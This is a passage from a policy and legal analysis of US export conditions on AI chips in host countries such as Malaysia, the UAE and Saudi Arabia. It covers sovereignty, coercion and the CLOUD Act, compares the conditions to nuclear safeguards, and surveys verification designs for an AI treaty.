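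Profit would explain both investments equally well, and neither gives the UAE another source of AI chips. Pasqal does not make them, and a Paris data center that ran on Nvidia hardware would still depend on American exports. The Paris site does offer the UAE computing power beyond the range of Iranian drones. Owning data centers abroad also suits a country short of specialists, since only about 15 percent of the UAE's AI workers studied in the UAE, according to a workforce report that Just Security cites.

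Farsakh expects Gulf governments to seek more independence from Washington in foreign policy, but he thinks this is unlikely to redirect their technology investment. American companies may diversify instead. Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, told Bloomberg that large cloud companies would probably spread their data centers across more of the world to reduce their risk. Without their long-term commitments, he said, the Gulf projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers". Jacopo Pichelli, who advises data center operators in the region, said that some foreign investors were going ahead almost as before and others preferred to wait.

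## Do the conditions infringe the host's sovereignty or discriminate between states?

Most of the American conditions are probably lawful under general international law, because a state may decide what its companies export and on what terms. The legal case for them is weakest where the November 2026 rule governs a foreign company that rents out chips it already owns. Host governments have a better argument that the conditions treat states unequally than that they infringe sovereignty, but there is no working court to decide it.

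### Can the United States regulate chips that are already abroad?

The *Lotus* case separates a state's power to make law from its power to enforce it abroad. It arose from a collision on the high seas in 1926, when the French steamer Lotus sank a Turkish ship and eight people died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch when he came ashore, and France objected. The judges split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The majority held that France had to show a rule forbidding the prosecution, because international law does not presume limits on what states may do.

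Many lawyers now put the burden on the regulating state, which they expect to have a recognized link to the conduct it regulates abroad. The link may be, for example, that part of the conduct takes place on the state's territory, that the person being regulated is its national, or that the conduct has a serious effect at home or threatens the state's security.

These links weaken as a chip moves through the supply chain. When Nvidia ships a server, the United States is regulating an American company. When a Malaysian company buys the server from a Taiwanese manufacturer, the main link is the American technology inside it. If the Malaysian company later rents the server to a Chinese customer, two foreign companies are trading a service outside the United States. According to WilmerHale, BIS appears to claim authority over that service as well as the chips in its November rule. BIS describes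 the rule more modestly, as a way to align protection against remote access with its existing controls on shipments.

European governments rejected a similar American claim in 1982. The Reagan administration had forbidden foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, so their American origin gave Washington no authority over the people who held them abroad. A Dutch court ordered Sensor Nederland, a subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver its goods despite the ban, and Reagan lifted the controls that November. The precedent is limited because one national court cannot settle international law and the United States has kept other controls on reexports ever since. Companies mostly obey those controls, perhaps to protect their supplies, and their compliance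 doesn't show that their governments accept the legal claim.

The United States can also argue that buyers accept the conditions by buying the chips. This argument is strong for an operator that buys after November 19, 2026, because a supplier that ships without a license must tell the buyer about the rule. But it is weak for an operator that bought its chips in 2024, when BIS's published advice was that export controls did not cover renting out computing power.

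None of this requires American officials to act on foreign soil without the host's consent. A remote off switch would raise a harder question, because an American agency could disable servers in Johor without any official crossing a border, and the effect would resemble a seizure. States disagree about whether such remote acts violate sovereignty, but the November rule does not depend on them.

### Is refusing to sell chips coercion?

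International law forbids a state to intervene in matters that another state may decide for itself, such as its economic system and foreign policy. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that coercion is the essence of unlawful intervention, and that the United States had intervened by arming and financing the contra rebels.

The court did not, however, regard US economic pressure on Nicaragua as a breach of the customary rule against intervention. The United States had stopped economic aid in 1981, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 percent in 1983 and imposed a trade embargo in 1985. The court did find that the embargo broke a 1956 friendship treaty between the two countries. A state may therefore generally stop trading with another unless it has promised to continue.

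If a full embargo did not count as intervention, refusing to sell one product hardly can. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Nicaragua could sell its sugar elsewhere, while a host that wants to train the most advanced models has few alternatives to American chips. The chip conditions also aim to change how hosts deal with China. A 1970 UN General Assembly declaration, which the court cited as evidence of customary law, says that states may not use economic measures to coerce another state into subordinating its sovereign rights. Lawyers have never agreed on how to distinguish that kind of coercion from ordinary bargaining.

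The European Union's 2023 Anti-Coercion Instrument uses a broader test. It treats a foreign government's trade or investment measure, or the threat of one, as coercion if the aim is to make the EU or a member state change a policy that is its own to choose. The regulation covers only pressure on the EU and its members, but by the same test, BIS's warning that it may restrict imports from countries that "tolerate evasion" could well count as coercion.

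The import threat differs from withholding chips because it could harm businesses that never bought chips, such as a Malaysian furniture maker, and so cannot avoid the penalty by giving them up. Import restrictions could also take away market access that the United States has promised to other members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), whereas a host that refuses the chip conditions loses chips it had no right to receive.

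### Was Malaysia's consent free?

Malaysian politicians argued about this in October 2025, within days of the signing of the trade agreement that contained the security clauses. Hassan Karim, a member of Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim's own party, told Parliament that the deal was "an act of surrender" and put Malaysia's concessions at RM1 trillion, according to The Nation's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed 'act of surrender' amid sovereignty concerns* (2025). He asked whether the country was giving away the sovereignty it had fought colonial powers for. Azmin Ali, an opposition leader and former trade minister, objected mainly to Article 5.1, which requires Malaysia to match certain American import restrictions on other countries. He said it would drive away investors who valued Malaysia's neutrality.

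Tengku Zafrul Aziz, then the trade minister, answered the next day. He said the government had no choice but to negotiate with its biggest trading partner and had obtained the best possible outcome. He also denied that Article 5.1 obliged Malaysia to adopt American policies. He said Malaysia would discuss each matter with Washington and act only "if necessary", in line with its own laws and on shared concerns.

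The text supports only part of this answer. In the version published by the World Trade Institute, the paragraph on import restrictions refers to a "shared" concern but does not contain the words "if necessary" or mention Malaysian law. The debate also largely left out Article 5.2, the clause that matters most to data centers. That article requires Malaysia to align with American export controls and does not limit this duty to shared concerns.

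Stronger wording might not have helped. Cambodia's agreement with the United States, signed at about the same time, commits Cambodia to matching American measures in a way that does not infringe its "sovereign interests". Yin argues that Cambodia must still adopt the measures and then work out for itself how to make them compatible with its sovereignty. He thinks the wording matters less than Washington's ability to withdraw trade privileges when it is dissatisfied.

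Consent under this kind of pressure is still legally valid. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by the threat or use of force in violation of the UN Charter. When governments negotiated the convention in 1968 and 1969, a group of developing countries proposed extending "force" to economic and political pressure. They withdrew the proposal after Western states opposed it, and the conference adopted a separate declaration condemning such pressure. Malaysia therefore could not escape the agreement merely by proving that it signed to avoid a 25 percent tariff.

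It is less clear whether the consent was free in the ordinary sense. Samirul Ariff Othman, a consultant quoted in the same article as Hassan and Azmin, said that countries sign these deals "because it is cheaper to sign than to be sanctioned." Wong Chen, who chaired the parliamentary committee reviewing the agreement, pointed out that it did not even give Malaysia certainty, because either government could still impose additional tariffs for security and other reasons. If Malaysia gives up its freedom to set policy in return for a tariff rate that Washington can raise again, the bargain looks poor, whether or not it is legally valid.

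Malaysia kept some ways out of the agreement. Once it is in force, either side can end it with 180 days' notice. In late November 2026, more than a year after signing, the government had still not ratified it. That delay is the best evidence that Malaysia had a real choice, although the new American tariff proposal shows that the choice still has consequences.

The November chip rule leaves operators a clearer choice. Johari Abdul Ghani, Zafrul's successor, said, "Whoever is willing to comply, comply, then you can buy the chip," according to Malaysiakini. But he also warned that operators should comply or leave Malaysia, which leaves them less free to refuse.

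### Do the rules treat similar hosts differently?

In the five newly restricted countries, the November rule treats companies differently by nationality, exempting American ones from the license requirement. BIS's nationality test can also override the host's view of which companies are local. International law usually assigns a company to the state where it is incorporated, so Malaysia may regard a Chinese group's Malaysian subsidiary as Malaysian. But BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that the location of the parent's headquarters is what counts for chip exports.

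The rule also treats host states differently from one another. Holland & Knight notes that the exception for the UAE covers preapproved organizations, while the exception for the other five countries covers only certain American-related companies. Even Israel, a much older American partner, is worse off than the UAE under one part of the rule. Chip designers headquartered in Israel cannot obtain the "authorized" status that exempts a designer's chips from some license requirements at the factory, because Israel is not in the favored country groups.

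BIS justifies the differences by the risk of diversion. A&O Shearman reports that BIS considers this risk unacceptable in the five countries. For Malaysia and Singapore, BIS can point to the Megaspeed case and several smuggling prosecutions, but there is much less public evidence for Brazil. The five are also not the only countries affected, since about 40 already needed licenses for advanced chips before November, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

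Risk also explains part of the preference for American companies. American prosecutors can reach a parent company in Seattle more easily than an independent operator in Bangkok. But nationality is an imperfect guide to trustworthiness. The largest smuggling case that American prosecutors have brought involves the co-founder of an American server maker, though no court has convicted him. A Singaporean telephone company with audited customers may well present less risk than some American firms, but the exemption makes no allowance for that.

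BIS also reviews applications under the data center control case by case, so a local company is not automatically shut out. But this does not answer the charge of favoritism, because case-by-case review gives officials more room to reward friends. License decisions are also confidential, so a rejected company usually cannot see why BIS approved a competitor.

The UAE's promotion in July 2026 shows that a host can improve its status, but it gives other governments little guidance on how to do so. BIS cited the UAE's controls on sensitive goods, its help in a war and the scale of its investment in the United States. Thailand or Indonesia could copy the controls, but not the wartime help or the scale of investment. If BIS published a standard based on customs records, inspections and prosecutions, hosts would know what they had to do, and outsiders could judge whether Washington applied it evenly.

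Trade law offers a possible remedy in theory. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which binds WTO members, forbids most export restrictions other than duties and requires members to treat one another's trade equally. Malaysia could argue that a license requirement for five named countries breaks both rules. The advantage for American companies is harder to challenge this way, because the equal-treatment rule compares foreign countries with one another, not with the country imposing the restriction.

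The United States would invoke the GATT's exception for essential security interests. In 2019, a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that panels may review how a government uses the exception, but Washington maintains that each government judges its own use. The WTO probably could not settle the matter. As Yin notes, the United States has for years blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeals body, so a government that loses before a panel can appeal to a body that cannot hear the case. In 2025 Malaysia joined a group of WTO members that settle appeals by arbitration, but the United States does not belong to it.

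### The CLOUD Act

A separate American law, the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act (CLOUD Act), requires communication and cloud companies under American jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", regardless of where they store it or which chips process it. Congress passed the act in 2018, while Microsoft was fighting an American warrant for emails that it stored in Ireland. Investigators generally need a warrant from a judge to obtain the content of stored messages and files.

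The act also allows the United States to make agreements with foreign governments that let each country's investigators send orders directly to the other's companies. The first two were with the United Kingdom and Australia. Where such an agreement exists, a provider can ask an American court to cancel or change an order that would make it break the partner country's law, if the customer is not American and does not live in the United States. In a host country without an agreement, the provider has to rely on the courts' general willingness to consider foreign law.

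Export conditions apply to the chips, but whether the CLOUD Act applies depends on the company holding the data. If a Malaysian ministry rents computing power from a purely Malaysian operator, the Nvidia chips inside do not bring its files under the act. If it rents from Microsoft, the act covers its files even if Microsoft stores them only in Malaysia. The November rule does not mention the act but extends its reach in practice, because it makes advanced chips easier for American companies to obtain than for local ones.

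Customers can protect stored files by encrypting them and keeping the key, because the act does not require companies to be able to decrypt data. This works less well for AI, because chips ordinarily have to decrypt data before processing it. In June 2025 a Microsoft France executive, Anton Carniaux, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent, though he said this had never happened. The risk is therefore mostly hypothetical, but a foreign ministry still has reason to consider it when choosing where to store its files.

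### Arrangements that openly share jurisdiction

Some governments have chosen to let foreign law apply in data centers on their territory. The best-known arrangement is the data embassy, a data center in one country that operates under another's jurisdiction and control. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed on the first in 2017, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. Estonia had suffered large cyberattacks in 2007 and wanted copies of its essential state records to survive even if it lost control of its territory. Luxembourg agreed not to enter the premises or seize the servers without Estonia's consent.

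Bahrain extended a similar idea to ordinary customers, giving up some authority to attract foreign data. Under a 2018 decree, data that foreign customers store with cloud companies in Bahrain falls under the law of the customer's home country, whose courts can order the cloud company to disclose it.

Saudi Arabia went further in its draft Global AI Hub Law, which its communications regulator opened for consultation on April 14, 2025. The draft provides for data embassies that host a foreign entity's systems "in accordance with the laws of a foreign country", in the words of Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). It proposes three types of hub. A foreign government would be the sole operator of a "private" hub, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025). The other two types would involve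 companies as operators. In the "virtual" type, a provider in Saudi Arabia would hold customers' content under the law of a foreign state that the kingdom has approved.

The law was apparently still a draft in the summer of 2026, though the evidence for this is unofficial. Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), a blog post from June 9, described it as under review after the consultation. In late July, DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) summarized many new Saudi AI policies and did not list the hub law among them.

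| Arrangement | What the host gives up | What the host keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg | Power to enter the premises or seize the servers without Estonia's consent | The land and the choice of guest |
| Bahrain's cloud law | Its own law's authority over foreign customers' data | Authority over the building, the staff and local customers' data |
| Private hub under the Saudi draft | Its own law's authority over what the foreign government runs there | The choice of which governments to admit |
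| American chip conditions | In practice, the final say over who rents large amounts of computing power | Its own law and police powers at the site |

In the first three arrangements, the host gives up authority through a treaty or its own law, so its public can find out what it conceded. With chip licenses, the public may never see the terms. The foreign state that gains authority also has a different connection to the site. Estonia owns the data in Luxembourg, but the United States may own neither the data nor the computers in a Malaysian data center that needs its permission.

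Embassy status would not protect data from American law, because the host's promise binds only the host. If a French ministry stored its files in a Saudi hub run by an American cloud company, Saudi officials might have to stay out, but an American court could still order the company to produce the files. Estonia avoided this problem by using a data center that belongs to the Luxembourg state.

Before Nvidia announced its first large sale to Saudi Arabia in May 2025, analysts and industry insiders told Computer Weekly that the hub law would help the kingdom obtain restricted chips by giving foreign computer systems embassy status. A hub under American law might reassure Washington, since American courts would have clearer authority over it. But BIS bases its licensing decisions on where chips are going and who will use them, and a Saudi law cannot change those decisions. If China opened a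 private hub in Riyadh and wanted Nvidia's best chips for it, the supplier would still need an American license.

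## What happened when nuclear suppliers set conditions on their customers' territory?

In the 1950s the United States acquired the right to inspect reactors and fuel that it exported to other countries. From the early 1960s it transferred most of these inspections to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. This transfer is the closest precedent for turning a supplier's conditions into international verification, and it worked partly because customers gained a say in the rules and the United States let inspectors into some of its own plants. AI chips are a harder case, mainly because nobody can tell from a chip what it has computed.

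### American inspectors abroad

Under Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the United States needs an agreement with a foreign government before American companies can sell it reactors or reactor fuel. The IAEA reports that the United States had reached cooperation agreements with 42 countries by the end of 1959. Iran was one of them, according to The National's *How US conditions on Saudi nuclear accord could torpedo the deal* (2026).

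The agreements for power reactors typically let American officials review the design, require the operator to keep records, and visit any place necessary to account for the fuel. The host government could send its own staff with them. If the host government broke the terms, the United States could stop deliveries and demand the return of what it had supplied. These terms were public, unlike most chip license conditions.

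The IAEA opened in 1957, but for several years it had no safeguards, its current system of declarations, accounting and inspections. David Fischer, who directed the agency's external relations at the time, wrote that nuclear supplies moved under American safeguards, those of a European organization, or none. Uranium was plentiful, so a customer that disliked one supplier's terms could often look for another supplier.

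Canada supplied India with a research reactor called CIRUS, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. They required India to promise peaceful use but did not require IAEA inspections. India used plutonium from CIRUS in its first nuclear test in 1974, which it described as a peaceful explosion. India had interpreted peaceful use differently from its suppliers, who had no inspectors at the reactor to detect the plan.

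### Passing the job to the IAEA

The IAEA's founding statute allows it to apply safeguards to a deal between two countries if they ask it to. The agency adopted its first safeguards system in 1961, for small reactors only, and extended it to large ones in 1964. In September 1963 the United States, Japan and the IAEA signed one of the first three-way agreements. IAEA inspectors took over the checks on what the United States had supplied to Japan, and the United States suspended its own inspection rights, which would revive if the IAEA stopped.

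The United States and Japan told the IAEA which reactors, equipment and fuel had passed between them, and the agency kept an inventory of these items and of the plutonium that the fuel produced. This inventory did not include anything Japan built or bought without American help.

Customers had several reasons to prefer IAEA inspectors to American ones. The agency's inspectors came from many countries, while an American inspector worked for the government of a commercial rival. A country that bought from more than one supplier could deal with a single inspectorate. Customers also had votes in the agency, and Japan and India sat on its first governing board, so they helped write the rules that applied to them. Malaysia, by contrast, can comment on a BIS chip rule but has no vote on it.

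The United States also gained, because international inspections caused it less diplomatic friction and made it easier to ask other suppliers to impose the same conditions.

India was the leading critic of safeguards. When governments negotiated the IAEA's statute in 1956, India's chief delegate, the physicist Homi Bhabha, argued that safeguards would fall on countries that needed outside help, while those with their own materials and know-how would escape them. Transferring inspections from the United States to the IAEA did not answer this objection, because buyers still had to accept safeguards as a condition of purchase. Host governments could make the same complaint about chips, since the United States regulates who rents them in Johor but not in Texas.

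### Euratom's separate path

France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg founded the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) in 1957, with its own inspectors. Under a 1958 agreement, the United States let Euratom inspect American nuclear supplies, although American officials could still verify that the system worked. Critics called this self-inspection. The United States accepted it largely because it wanted European integration to succeed.

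The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, required member states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. Euratom's members did not want to replace an inspectorate they trusted, or to pay for two complete sets of inspections. A compromise agreement that took effect in 1977 let Euratom keep its inspectors, while the IAEA checked their findings and kept the right to do its own inspections. Argentina and Brazil later created a joint inspectorate that also works alongside the IAEA.

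Euratom could bargain for its own inspection system because it could offer an alternative to American inspectors. Neither the Gulf states nor Southeast Asia has a common body that could inspect data centers.

### When the supplier changed the rules

A 1963 agreement committed the United States to supply fuel for thirty years to two American-built reactors at Tarapur, India. After India's 1974 nuclear test, Congress passed a law in 1978 that required customers not recognized as nuclear weapon states to put all their nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards. India refused, arguing that a new American law could not alter an existing contract. American deliveries ended, and in 1982 France agreed to supply the fuel instead, with IAEA safeguards still in place at Tarapur.

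The reactors kept running because India found another supplier and because inspections of the reactors no longer depended on American officials. A data center operator that bought its chips before November 2026 is in a similar position because its supplier added a condition after the sale, but Nvidia would be harder to replace.

### From listed items to whole countries

The early agreements covered only what a supplier had sold, while the NPT's safeguards covered all the nuclear material a country declared, wherever it came from. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had hidden a weapons program from the IAEA, partly at sites next to the ones the agency had been visiting.

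Governments responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access, including to sites where a country has declared no nuclear material. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that favors strict controls, 144 states and Euratom have ratified such an agreement.

American conditions on chips resemble the nuclear safeguards of the 1950s in that they apply only to American technology, not to all of a country's computing. If Malaysia filled a data center with Chinese-made chips whose use broke no American rule, the conditions would not apply there.

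### The UAE's "gold standard"

The UAE built its Barakah nuclear plant with a South Korean company, but the reactor design contains American technology. The National concludes that the UAE therefore needed a Section 123 agreement with Washington. The United States had leverage over a Korean sale, much as it now has over Nvidia chips made in Taiwan.

An early version of the US-UAE nuclear cooperation agreement dates from January 2009. The two governments signed a new version on May 21, and it took effect on December 17, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*. The UAE gave up enrichment and reprocessing on its territory. Enrichment raises the share of uranium's fissile form and can produce either reactor fuel or bomb material. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel.

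The UAE agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory, which President Obama called the first obligation of its kind in an American agreement in his *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Proposed Agreement for Cooperation* (2009). If the UAE breaks this obligation, the United States can stop cooperating, demand the return of what it supplied, and end the agreement with 90 days' notice. The United States can also have certain nuclear material removed from the country in exceptional circumstances. The UAE had to bring an Additional Protocol into force before the United States would license exports.

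The UAE had announced in 2008 that it would rely on foreign fuel, so its 2009 agreement with the United States made an existing policy binding. In return, the United States promised to "endeavor" to ensure a reliable fuel supply (U.S. House of Representatives, *Agreement for Cooperation*, 2009). That promise is weaker than the UAE's because the United States could try and fail without breaking it.

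The UAE also obtained protection against being the only country in the region to accept such strict terms. The United States confirmed that the UAE's terms would be "no less favorable" than those it gave any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons. If one of those states gets a better deal, the UAE can ask for consultations on amending its own. The ban would not lift automatically, and the United States could refuse to change it.

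### Saudi Arabia refuses the same terms

Saudi Arabia negotiated with the United States for more than a decade without accepting the UAE's terms. It wants to keep the right to enrich uranium, which the NPT does not forbid. In 2023 its energy minister said the kingdom planned to develop the entire nuclear fuel cycle, including producing enriched uranium for export. Outsiders worry because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would develop a nuclear bomb if Iran did.

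The Trump administration dropped two conditions that the president had set on a nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia. The U.S. and Saudi energy ministers signed a nuclear cooperation agreement on July 20 and 22, 2026. On July 23, President Trump made it conditional on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognized Israel (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*). He also wrote that there would be no enrichment. Neither condition is in the text that the administration sent to Congress on August 24.

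| Term | UAE, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Banned | Possible if both governments agree in writing after a two-year joint study |
| Highest enrichment level | Not applicable | 5 percent at first; up to 20 percent after another study |
| IAEA inspections | Additional Protocol, covering the whole country | Ordinary safeguards, with stronger inspections at "covered sites" |
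| Publication | Agreement public | Agreement public, but two side letters confidential |

The Saudi arrangement revives the form of the 1960s agreements. The United States and Saudi Arabia have a bilateral safeguards agreement, which the IAEA will carry out if its board approves. Inspectors can visit a covered site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. Saudi Arabia must list the sites, describe what happens in each building, and update this information every year.

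Analysts disagree about the limit to covered sites. The Arms Control Association argues that it leaves the IAEA without a clear right to follow up suspicions elsewhere in the country, the problem that Iraq exposed. Richard Nephew, a former American negotiator with Iran, takes a more favorable view in War on the Rocks' *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought* (2026). He reads the agreement as committing Saudi Arabia to carry out sensitive nuclear work only at covered sites and only with the United States, which amounts to an American veto. He adds that the IAEA can already request a special inspection anywhere in the kingdom under their ordinary agreement, and that it reported Iran to the UN Security Council under similar rules.

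The protection Nephew describes depends on Saudi Arabia continuing to work only with the United States. According to the Arms Control Association, the Wall Street Journal reported that if the joint study comes out against a plant, the kingdom could enrich uranium alone or with another partner after ten years. If that is correct, the veto could expire, and a new plant might fall outside the stronger inspections. The confidential letters may settle this. Special inspections are also a weak fallback, because North Korea refused one in 1993 and announced that it was leaving the NPT.

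As of December 3, 2026, the U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement was not yet in force. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, projected that it would take effect later that month. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and could make the agreement difficult to carry out. The White House still insists that cooperation will go ahead only if Saudi Arabia joins the Abraham Accords.

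AIPAC's *Congress Must Carefully Review U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Agreement* (2026), a memo from the pro-Israel lobby group, warns that the agreement could also lead the UAE to seek an amendment to its own. The UAE could argue that its terms became worse than Saudi Arabia's as soon as the Saudi agreement took effect, since Saudi Arabia would then have a path to enrichment. Washington could answer that the two countries remain equal until it approves a Saudi enrichment plant.

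### The same phrase for AI chips

When Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba signed the nuclear agreement for the UAE in 2009, his government was already calling its approach a "new global gold standard" (UAE Embassy, *President Obama advances US-UAE Bilateral Nuclear Energy Agreement*, 2009). On November 19, 2025, when the United States approved chips for G42, Al Otaiba said the two countries were setting a new "Gold Standard" for securing AI models, chips, data and access (*Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, 2025).

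In its nuclear agreement with the United States, the UAE publicly promised not to enrich uranium, a specific commitment that Congress could review and IAEA inspectors could check. Its published AI commitments are much vaguer, and the security conditions for G42's chips remain secret. Nothing public suggests that the UAE has given up any use of AI as it gave up enrichment.

The order of events also differs. In the nuclear case, the UAE accepted strict terms first and needed protection in case a neighbor got easier ones. In the chip case, the UAE got the easier terms first, in July 2026, and Saudi Arabia has a reason to ask for the same. An equal-terms clause would have helped Riyadh and made it harder for Washington to favor one host.

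### Where the comparison fails

#### Counting

Chips are easier to count than much nuclear material because each chip is a separate, identifiable object. Inspectors can also count fuel rods, seal a reactor and compare its records with the material that goes in and comes out, but measurements at a plant that processes uranium as powder or gas always have some error.

The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of the fissile isotope in highly enriched uranium, as about enough for one bomb, and plans its inspections to detect the loss of that much. Governments have not agreed on an equivalent number of chips, and BIS's licensing threshold is far too low to serve as one.

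#### Seeing what the equipment did

An analyst can estimate from spent nuclear fuel how long it was in the reactor and how much plutonium it contains. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces in an enrichment plant and find particles that show how highly the operator enriched its uranium. An AI chip, however, looks the same whether it has trained a dangerous model or answered customers' questions. The evidence of its use is in logs and stored files, which the operator or its customer can delete.

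A reactor's purpose is also easier to see than a data center's. A power plant normally supplies the grid and refuels every year or two, and unusually frequent shutdowns can suggest that someone wants weapons-grade plutonium. An enrichment plant is a better comparison for a data center, because the same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material. The agreement with the UAE dealt with that ambiguity by banning the machines. A host could hardly accept a similar ban on chips, because the chips that train advanced models also run the services it wants.

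Timing also makes AI training difficult to inspect. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, and of plutonium still in spent fuel within three months. At peak speed, 35,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 33 days. A real training run would take longer because chips rarely sustain their peak speed, but an inspector who came every three months might still miss most of it. G42's 2025 approval covered up to 35,000 much more powerful chips.

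#### Inspections in the supplier state

The United States offered to open some of its own civil plants to IAEA inspection, starting with four small reactors in 1962 and adding the Yankee nuclear power station in Massachusetts in 1964. During the NPT negotiations, West Germany and Japan objected that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and expose commercial secrets while American companies escaped. In response, President Johnson offered in December 1967 to put American nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards, except those with direct national security significance.

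The US offer to accept IAEA inspections took effect only in 1980. The IAEA chooses from a list of eligible American plants, and it has inspected only a few, since checking a country that openly has nuclear weapons is a poor use of its budget. The inspections therefore produced little information about American nuclear activity. They mattered politically because they showed customers that the United States would accept some of the same intrusion.

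Under the chip arrangements in force in early December 2026, no foreign government or international body had a published right to inspect an American AI data center. The UAE has promised to invest in such sites, but an investor's access to company accounts is different from an inspector's right to examine the machines.

An offer like Johnson's would be harder to make for AI. The United States could exclude its weapons plants and still have many civil reactors to show inspectors. But a large American data center may serve both commercial customers and government agencies, so a national security exception could exempt many of the most important sites.

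## What would an AI treaty need from the states that host the data centers?

A treaty limiting AI training would need host states to declare the data centers on their territory, admit inspectors and make local companies cooperate. Only the host can legally let foreign officials into a building. Most other evidence would come from the chip supplier's sales records and the operator's logs.

No government has agreed to such a treaty, and the detailed designs come from researchers. These designs mostly treat the state where the chips are as the state that controls them. That works for an American company's data center in Texas but less well in Abu Dhabi, where an Emirati company may own the chips, an American company may run them, and foreign tenants may use them.

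### What the published designs ask of hosts

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction, and acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for their plan. The draft would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval. The United States and China would initially be the only members of the Executive Council that governs the treaty, and a technical body would coordinate the monitoring.

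This draft treaty would reach much further into host countries than American export rules do. Each member would have to declare every cluster in its jurisdiction with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. BIS's threshold for serving Chinese customers is about 47 times as high. The treaty would also cover Chinese-made chips, which American conditions mostly don't.

In return, hosts that joined the treaty could normally buy chips from other members, while countries outside it normally could not. Council members would pay the regular budget. But a host outside the council could only recommend treaty changes to it.

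Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by researchers at RAND and elsewhere, describe ways to check compliance rather than a treaty. They consider only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Companies that own or use that much computing power would declare it, and inspectors could check the declarations in six ways:

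- security features inside the chips
- devices that sample the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs
- programs for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Baker and colleagues discuss host states mainly as a risk, since a host could misuse the chips on its territory or rent them to a treaty member. They suggest using export controls and energy policy to keep chips in cooperative countries. They also suggest that inspectors could expect a host government or cloud company to notice and report violations early, and could treat silence as a sign of complicity. That would be a harsh test for Malaysia, whose trade ministry lacked details of data centers' Chinese customers in November 2026.

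*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) compares several possible agreements and makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, according to IAPS, a think tank whose researchers contributed to it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which led the work, says verification should ideally show one party that another is following the rules while both keep their most important secrets. This is more complicated in a foreign-operated data center, where the host, owner, operator and tenants may all have secrets to protect.

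Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make agreements credible without exposing state or company secrets. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines each of the nuclear agency's methods as a possible model for AI.

Another design would partly bypass the host. In Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the companies responsible for the chips report their computing to agencies in their home countries and to an international agency, and the hardware also reports directly to the international agency. If an American company were responsible for the chips at an Abu Dhabi site, it would report to an agency in Washington and to the international agency, and the UAE might learn less than either. Aguirre proposes that the United States, China and any other countries that make advanced chips negotiate the agreement, so most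 data center hosts would join later.

### Which state answers for the chips?

Baker and colleagues assume that if the party under inspection, which they call the "Prover", is a government, it could constrain private companies on its territory. The UAE could do this with its courts and police, but it might struggle to obtain records or passwords that an American operator keeps in the United States. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher, 2024) concentrates on AI development that involves the state, where a government is more likely to have the information inspectors need.

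The UAE and the United States both have jurisdiction over an American-run site in Abu Dhabi, so the word "jurisdiction" does not settle which government must declare the chips there under the draft treaty. Both might declare the same chips, or each might leave it to the other.

Scher and colleagues handle a similar problem better in their proposed ban on certain AI research. They imagine a company in one country hiring an employee in another who remotely operates chips in a third, and they would make each state responsible for preventing the part that happens under its jurisdiction. A treaty could divide duties at a data center the same way. The host state could answer for the building and the chip count, the operator's home state for the operator's records, and the tenant's home state for what the tenant trains.

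### Who can do each task now?

The table shows what each party could do in early December 2026, without new treaty powers.

| Task | Host state | Supplier state | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare sites | Yes, for projects it has approved | Partly, from licenses and intelligence | Yes, for its own sites |
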